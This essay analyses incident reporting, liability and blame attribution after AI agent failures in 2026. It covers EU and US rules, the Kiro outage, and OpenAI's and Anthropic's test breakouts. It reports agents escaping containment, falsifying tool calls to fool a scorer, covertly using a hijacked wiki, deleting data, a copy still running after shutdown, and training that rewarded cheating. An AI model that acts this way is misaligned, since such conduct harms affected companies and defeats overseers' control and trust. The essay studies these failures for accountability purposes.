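The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents that directly or indirectly lead to serious harm. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 because the main rules for high-risk systems have been postponed.

According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if it doesn't yet know the exact cause. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the link is to the whole system, the hiring agent's provider would have to report the incident regardless of whether the fault lay in planted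 text, the model or the scaffold. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, which is consistent with this low threshold.

The provider must then investigate. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. Rewriting an agent's prompt after an incident may make a faithful replay impossible. Saving a complete copy of the system first would allow both a quick fix and a later replay.

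Separate rules cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. They must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

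The first report covers the chain of events, but the root cause can wait for the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, with updates at least every four weeks until then. The root-cause analysis must describe the model's harmful outputs and what contributed to them, including "the inputs used" and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, so it covers adversarial input, model error and scaffolding faults. Anthropic named a cause for its break-ins within days and revised it a month later, which this timetable would have allowed.

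The code's main weakness is that signatories report only "to the best of their knowledge". They must keep the gathered information for five years, but this doesn't require them to record every prompt before an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the Commission wants providers to track relevant information before an incident, because it is easily lost or overwritten. The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to disclose their own mistakes.

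California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws cover developers of the largest models and require much less information about causes.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Must the company give a cause? |
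|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident probably linked to a high-risk system | 15 days or less | Only a likely link at first; it must then investigate |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days | Yes, in the final report |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | No |

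SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report to California's Office of Emergency Services includes the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

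None of the deletions at Replit, at PocketOS or in Summer Yue's inbox would come close to these thresholds. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under the deception rule, since agents falsified tool calls to fool a scorer. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control, or that small, obvious falsifications don't show a higher catastrophic risk. Under the deception rule, a company also has to do some attribution before it knows whether it must report, because false log entries caused by a software bug are not deception.

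### Missing evidence in claims for damages

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

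Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for destroyed data only if they don't use it for professional purposes. The directive therefore wouldn't cover the losses at Replit and PocketOS. It also wouldn't cover the leak of the office manager's contracts, because leaks don't count as destruction. Businesses have to rely on their contracts or on national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to obtain in many fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

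In an invented example, a woman in Lyon buys an agent that organises photographs in online storage and asks it to sort her family pictures by year. The next day 8,000 of them are gone, and she pays a recovery company €900 to get them back. The agent's maker has kept the times of the model calls but no prompts, commands or tool results. The model may have mistaken the pictures for duplicates, the scaffold may have supplied the wrong folder, or a caption in a shared album may have contained a planted instruction.

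She would normally have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive helps her in several steps:

1. **Disclosure.** If her claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, with protection for trade secrets. Her request to the agent and a list of the missing files should be enough to make it plausible.
2. **Withheld evidence.** If the firm has relevant records and doesn't disclose them as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Here the firm has nothing more to disclose, so this presumption may not apply.
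3. **Obvious malfunction.** The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Deleting pictures that the user asked to have sorted probably qualifies.
4. **Excessive difficulty.** If it doesn't, and the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The court can presume the causal link on the same basis.

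The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need evidence. If the woman had told the agent to delete the pictures, only a transcript would show it. Proof of an injection might not free the firm from liability, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage. She could therefore win without anyone finding out which of the three causes led to the deletion. The firm would still need to know the cause to fix the agent and, if the model was at fault, to recover some of the money from the model's supplier.

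A firm that never kept logs may be better placed on the second step than one that kept them and refuses to hand them over. That seems perverse, but the advantage is small if the customer can use either later step. A fair objection is that a firm with a sound product could lose simply because it can't prove its innocence. The best answer is that the firm chose what to record and could have kept the transcript cheaply, while the customer had no such choice.

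US federal courts also treat lost evidence differently from evidence that never existed. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. The court can do this only if that party had a duty to preserve the records, because it faced or expected a lawsuit, and intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone notices the harm usually carries no such penalty.

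Time limits widen the gap. Under the directive, a customer must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who made the product, and normally within ten years of the product going on the market. A provider that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted them years before the claim.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal tests

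The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued the Act therefore doesn't cover these tests.

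The exemption is strongest for the unreleased research model that led the Hugging Face attack, and much weaker for any model already on sale when the test took place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, and some of the Claude models that broke out of Anthropic's tests became commercial products, so the strength of the exemption for each depends on whether it was released before the test.

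The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay inside such an environment, but the agents acted on real companies' systems. A court would have to decide whether the definition depends on where the developer intended the test to take place or where the agents actually acted. The exclusion is meant to protect people outside the laboratory, which favours the second reading.

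Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may still cover models a company uses only internally. One basis is the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use of an AI system in the Union. But the definition concerns systems, not models, and may not apply if the tests ran outside Europe. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be.

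According to the law firm page WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission's powers over general-purpose models include access to a model for evaluation. If the Act covers the research model, the Commission could ask for the replays that the outside investigators couldn't run. Otherwise, OpenAI alone decides whether anyone runs them.

### Official inquiries in December 2026

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but Constantin reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests.

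*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its request for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. It had not opened formal proceedings, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it could do so in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is one way around the exemption. A fine could reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose it only on 2 August, after the break-ins, which may give the companies another argument.

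OpenAI has also filed an incident report about a separate case, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the activity, and that the Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI sent the report. Nobody has shown measurable harm. The case exposes a gap in the code of practice, whose deadlines depend mainly on the type of harm and not on how far the agents departed from their instructions.

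*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists US inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida are also running separate investigations, and California's has issued a subpoena. A subpoena can cover internal messages and decisions that OpenAI's agreement with its outside investigators excluded. None of these inquiries appears to have published findings about the cause by early December.

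### Proposals for independent investigation

Official investigators usually try to establish whether a company broke the law, which may not require a full account of the cause. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require independent verification of AI companies' safety. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports this provision, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to their employees'. Verification would help find weak safeguards before an incident, but it would not necessarily give anyone the right to investigate afterwards, and a company can withdraw a promise of access.

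Drawing on the Hugging Face investigation, Singh argues that outsiders need enough time to check the evidence, authority to examine the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour, and protection against losing access when their conclusions are unwelcome. In that investigation, outsiders had six days and worked under an agreement that excluded the safeguards, so neither of the first two conditions was met.

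Singh would also require OpenAI to record its evidence and reasons whenever it restarts a test after a failure. Investigators could use such a record to see what staff knew when they resumed the test on 7 July, which even perfect agent logs would not show.

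## Who gains from each explanation: the Kiro outage and the word "rogue"

Companies usually announce the cause of an agent's failure before anyone outside has seen the evidence, and the cause they name can affect their sales, reputation and position in court. Amazon and the Financial Times, for example, agree on most of the facts about an outage in December 2025 but name different causes.

### One outage, two explanations

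The outage involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Financial Times reported the outage on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro change a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

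Within a day, Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length and extent | 13 hours | An "extremely limited" event affecting one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Immediate cause | Kiro chose to delete the environment | Someone had misconfigured a role, which sets what its holder may do |
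| Part played by AI | Engineers let an agent act without intervening | A coincidence |
| A second AWS outage | Yes, also involving an AI tool | "Entirely false" |

The disagreement about a second outage turned out to be narrow. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The access settings are barely in dispute. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and nobody else had to approve its changes. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* describes the same settings and adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

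Both accounts can therefore be true. The outage would not have happened if the role had been narrower or if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or without one. That is correct about what the role allowed, but it doesn't show that an engineer with the same role and problem would have deleted the environment.

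Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon could test this claim by replaying Kiro's task in a copy of the system and asking engineers who don't know the case how they would fix the same problem. Amazon would be right if Kiro deleted the environment about as often as the engineers proposed doing so, but if Kiro deleted it in 30 of 100 replays and only one engineer in 100 proposed it, the agent's involvement was not a coincidence.

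A transcript would also show what the engineer had authorised. An engineer who approved a request to delete that environment made a plain user error, while one who had given Kiro general permission to make changes left the choice to the agent, even if granting that permission was unwise. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a transcript, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

Amazon made the agent, ran the system and employed the engineer, so it was responsible under both explanations. The choice between them matters more for sales. GeekWire points out that AWS sells such tools to its customers, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome.

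The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) errs in the other direction. This machine-written database entry calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed them. It also attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system, which neither side had shown.

### Amazon's retail outages

The argument resumed in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

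The deletion could have been an attempt to protect Amazon's AI products or a correction to a draft that overstated their role. In its public reply, Amazon acknowledged that one of the incidents involved an AI tool but called the cause "unrelated to AI". In the same reply, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Those two claims are compatible only if the engineer would have made the same mistake without the tool, for example by reading the wiki directly. If the page was visibly old and the tool presented its contents as current, the tool made a difference. Amazon emphasized the systems that let one engineer's error spread further than it should have. Those systems may well be the best thing to fix, but the tool's advice is still relevant.

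### Interests of the five parties

Each party to an agent's failure stands to gain or lose depending on which cause is blamed. The table shows who usually gains or loses from each explanation, though contracts and national laws can change this.

| Party | An attacker | The model | The scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Gets some sympathy, but buyers ask why the model complied | Loses most: retraining is slow, every product using the model looks risky, and calls for regulation grow | Gains if another firm built the scaffold; otherwise usually has a quick repair to make |
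| Agent builder | Shares the blame with a criminal, but must pay for better defences | Can blame its supplier and perhaps recover costs | Loses most: pays for the repair and may be liable for a defective product |
| Deploying company | Looks like a victim, but may have to report a breach | Can blame a supplier, but may have to stop using the agent | Can blame the builder, unless its own staff chose the settings |
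| User | Escapes blame, but the attacker may never pay | Has a company to claim against | Has a company to claim against, unless it calls the setting "user error" |
| Security vendor | Can sell attack detection | Can sell monitoring, unless buyers decide to wait for a better model | Can sell access controls |

A company's interests are harder to predict when it has several roles. OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models and were also running the tests during which the models broke out, so blaming the scaffold meant admitting their own carelessness, but it spared the products they sell. Blaming the model can even flatter its developer if the model sounds powerful enough. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post whose writer identifies as AI, reports that OpenAI's first description of its incident referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Axios' *AI agents have a history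 of escaping tests* (2026) quotes a security executive, Antani, who accuses the leading labs of "fear-mongering" and says practitioners are rolling their eyes.

Security vendors also have an interest in how these incidents are explained. Obsidian Security's *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs* denies that either company's incident involved an alignment failure, and concludes that businesses must govern what agents can access. Vendor executives interviewed in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) warn businesses not to assume that an AI provider's built-in safeguards will be enough. This advice helps sell security products, but it is also sound. The denial of an alignment failure needs separate evidence, which a vendor can't easily provide without the transcripts.

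### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Many headlines about the attack on Hugging Face described OpenAI's agents as "rogue". Scientific American objects that the word suggests rebellion or malice, and quotes the academic Alan Woodward, who denies that the agent was "running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* agrees that no model went rogue, since each was pursuing its assigned goal, but adds that OpenAI's model seems to have recognised a boundary and treated it as an obstacle. An agent can therefore be misaligned without being rogue in the sense of turning against its makers.

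Nguyen and colleagues reject both words. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that an inquiry that starts with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, calling the agents autonomous makes the attack seem novel and unforeseeable, when managers had many chances to prevent it.

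Their evidence is a 64-day timeline that starts with the 26 May warning, which did not lead to a shutdown. On 5 July, an alert showed that someone or something had gained administrator control of the agents' shared software repository. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later. On 20 July, it confirmed that its own models were responsible for the attack. It then took three days to shut down the research models, and on 29 July it found a last copy still running.

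The timeline makes one warning look larger than it was by listing the figures for July's message board under the 27 June alert. Even so, the sequence is strong evidence of poor management, and the models' motives, whatever they were, would not excuse it.

It is less clear whether the word "misaligned" helps OpenAI's defence. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "unintended" and as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. That wording could help against a charge that requires intent, but it could hurt in a negligence case, because a company that knew its model tended to cross boundaries had more reason to take precautions. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is more exposed to a claim after learning that the dog bites. A finding of misalignment, combined with the warnings in May and June, would similarly strengthen the case against OpenAI.

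Security specialists object to the word "rogue" for a more practical reason. Hermes summarises interviews with about half a dozen of them, which CSO Online published in October 2026. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, blamed a badly configured hole in the containment rather than the agents' intelligence. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND noted that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". According to the summary, the specialists think the labs treat security as a branch of AI safety, consider themselves the experts, and reject advice from people who have built isolated systems for decades.

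Others had already reached the same view. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular, who saw no sign that OpenAI had taken basic measures to isolate the model. The criticism of the monitoring is harder to answer than Chipman's, which is somewhat too strong because OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and they got out through flaws unknown at the time.

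The best reply is that stronger containment would have prevented this attack but would not have changed what the agents tried to do. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, Sabin (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Three other cases support this view.

The French company Mistral said in October that its new model had tried to operate outside its test environment before staff cut it off. Wallach rightly cites this as an example of good monitoring, but a report that recorded only containment failures would omit the attempt.

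Evan Peña of the security startup Armadin told Axios that an agent in a basic hacking exercise tried to break out of the exercise's virtual machine, after reasoning that the answer might be on the system behind it. His company had to learn to add rules and context to stop such behaviour. Practitioners cite experiences like this to show that the labs' incidents were nothing new. These experiences also show that the tendency is not limited to one company's careless set-up.

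No containment failed in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, counts 19 unsanctioned actions, all by agents that already had permission to use the internet. Bhushan describes the problem as one of authority, because the agents could do more than anyone intended. Most useful agents in ordinary work can too. The office manager's agent can't sort mail without access to the mailbox, and a sandbox won't stop it from misusing a tool it needs.

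The specialists are therefore right about the easiest way to have protected Hugging Face, and Nguyen and colleagues are right about who should answer for the failure. Neither point is evidence against model error as a cause. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) had already described the incident in July as exposing gaps in security, monitoring and alignment together, and the later evidence supports that description better than any one-word label.

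### Explanations that hurt the company giving them

Companies do not always choose the cause that suits them. Anthropic did not keep its explanation of July 2026, which mainly blamed the set-up of its tests. It spent weeks on experiments that made its models look worse and published the results. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, reports that OpenAI had also admitted that its incidents went further than it first said. OpenAI's technical report described how training had rewarded cheating.

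An admission like this deserves more weight than a convenient explanation, as Bayes' rule shows in an example with invented figures. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the scaffold alone caused a failure or that the model was also at fault. Companies blame only the scaffold in 90 per cent of the first kind of case and 60 per cent of the second, and otherwise admit model error. If a company blames only the scaffold, the probability that the scaffold alone was at fault rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If it admits model error, the probability of model error rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A self-serving explanation is therefore still evidence, but weak evidence.

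Anthropic's revision may have partly served its interests. The company markets itself partly on its concern for safety, so a frank report could improve its reputation. It may also have expected METR to find the problem. It had newer models that sometimes behaved better, which made it easier to criticise an old one. None of this suggests that the findings were wrong, and a company that cared only about short-term publicity would not have looked for them.

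According to Hermes, Google, by contrast, disclosed that September that a Gemini model had entered three outside systems in May, and its security vice-president Heather Adkins said the model thought they "were part of the test". Google declined to call this misalignment. Anthropic had given nearly the same explanation in July but withdrew it nine days before Google's disclosure, after its replays cast doubt on it. Google's account may still be correct, but it needs to be tested with similar replays.

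Engineering habits can also produce an explanation that looks self-serving. In a blameless review, staff describe what they did without fear of punishment, and reviewers look for changes that would prevent a repeat. Such a review tends to settle on a permission or a missing check because those are easy to change. Amazon says it has used its own review process, Correction of Error, for more than two decades and reviews incidents whether or not customers noticed them. Its new peer-review rule is the kind of change such a process might recommend.

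But "user error" still blames a person, and "not AI" protects a product. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, criticises both of Amazon's replies as attempts to cope with bad news more than to inform. In a passage reproduced by jmason.ie (2026), Quinn writes that a healthy engineering culture would accept that an AI tool had contributed and explain what it was changing. Amazon did explain what it was changing after the Kiro outage, but it could have done so without the denial.

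xAI's explanations of the conduct of its chatbot Grok in 2025 also protected the model. In May, the company attributed Grok's remarks about South Africa to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update that had reintroduced old instructions, and said that the underlying model was not the source. Both accounts are plausible, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the first incident. Published prompts let outsiders check the instructions. They don't show why the model followed bad ones so readily, or whether another model would have done the same.

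### Remedies for biased attribution

Outside investigators are the most obvious remedy, but independence from the company is not enough. The team that studied OpenAI's agents worried about future invitations while drafting its report. Investigators also tend to find what they are trained to look for. Researchers who study misalignment may be quicker to notice a dangerous tendency, and network engineers may be quicker to notice an open port. An investigation of a serious incident should therefore include both kinds of expert, and someone other than the company should appoint them.

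Such a team could also combine evidence that nobody inside the company has seen together. Singh describes how the same agents' activity looked like odd model behaviour to researchers, suspicious use of credentials to security systems and a service fault to infrastructure staff. Each group tended to respond with its own kind of repair. Singh draws a parallel between OpenAI's decisions to continue and the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers and managers had repeatedly judged known technical problems acceptable. Singh proposes a safety team that assesses every group's findings and can stop a test from restarting.

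Publishing transcripts costs less and lets people with different interests check the same evidence. A transcript of Kiro's session, with names and secrets removed, would probably do more to settle what happened than either of Amazon's blog posts. The main danger is that a company can publish only the passage in which the model sounds reasonable. It should release the whole run that led to the harm, along with a random sample of similar runs in which nothing went wrong. If some of the material is too sensitive to publish, an outside investigator could confirm that the released part is representative.

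Shared standards of evidence would help readers judge an announcement even when they can't see the records. A company that names or rules out a cause could say which test supports the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "An attacker caused it" | The planted text, and replays in which the harm becomes much rarer without it |
| "The model caused it" | The exact prompt, and replays in which other models given it usually avoid the harm |
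| "A wrong setting caused it" | The setting at the time, and a test in which the right one blocks the action |
| "It was not the AI" | Evidence that a person or simpler tool would probably have done the same |
| "The model thought it was a test" | Replays in which changing that belief changes the action |

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage meets the third standard fairly well if the role was as Amazon describes it, but it doesn't meet the fourth. A standard like this would not stop a company from choosing a convenient cause, but it would make it much easier to notice when a company rules out another cause without evidence.

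The remaining remedy is to separate fixing failures from assigning blame, so that a company risks less by naming a cause. US aviation law does this in part by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Claimants can still use the underlying facts, and courts and regulators reach their own conclusions. The same rule for AI incidents would let a company admit that its model behaved badly without giving every claimant a complete case against it.

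Nguyen and colleagues might fairly object that companies could use such protection to avoid accountability. The protection should therefore cover only the investigators' conclusions, not the logs, staff messages or decisions to continue after a warning. It should also depend on full cooperation, so a company that withholds or alters its records loses it.
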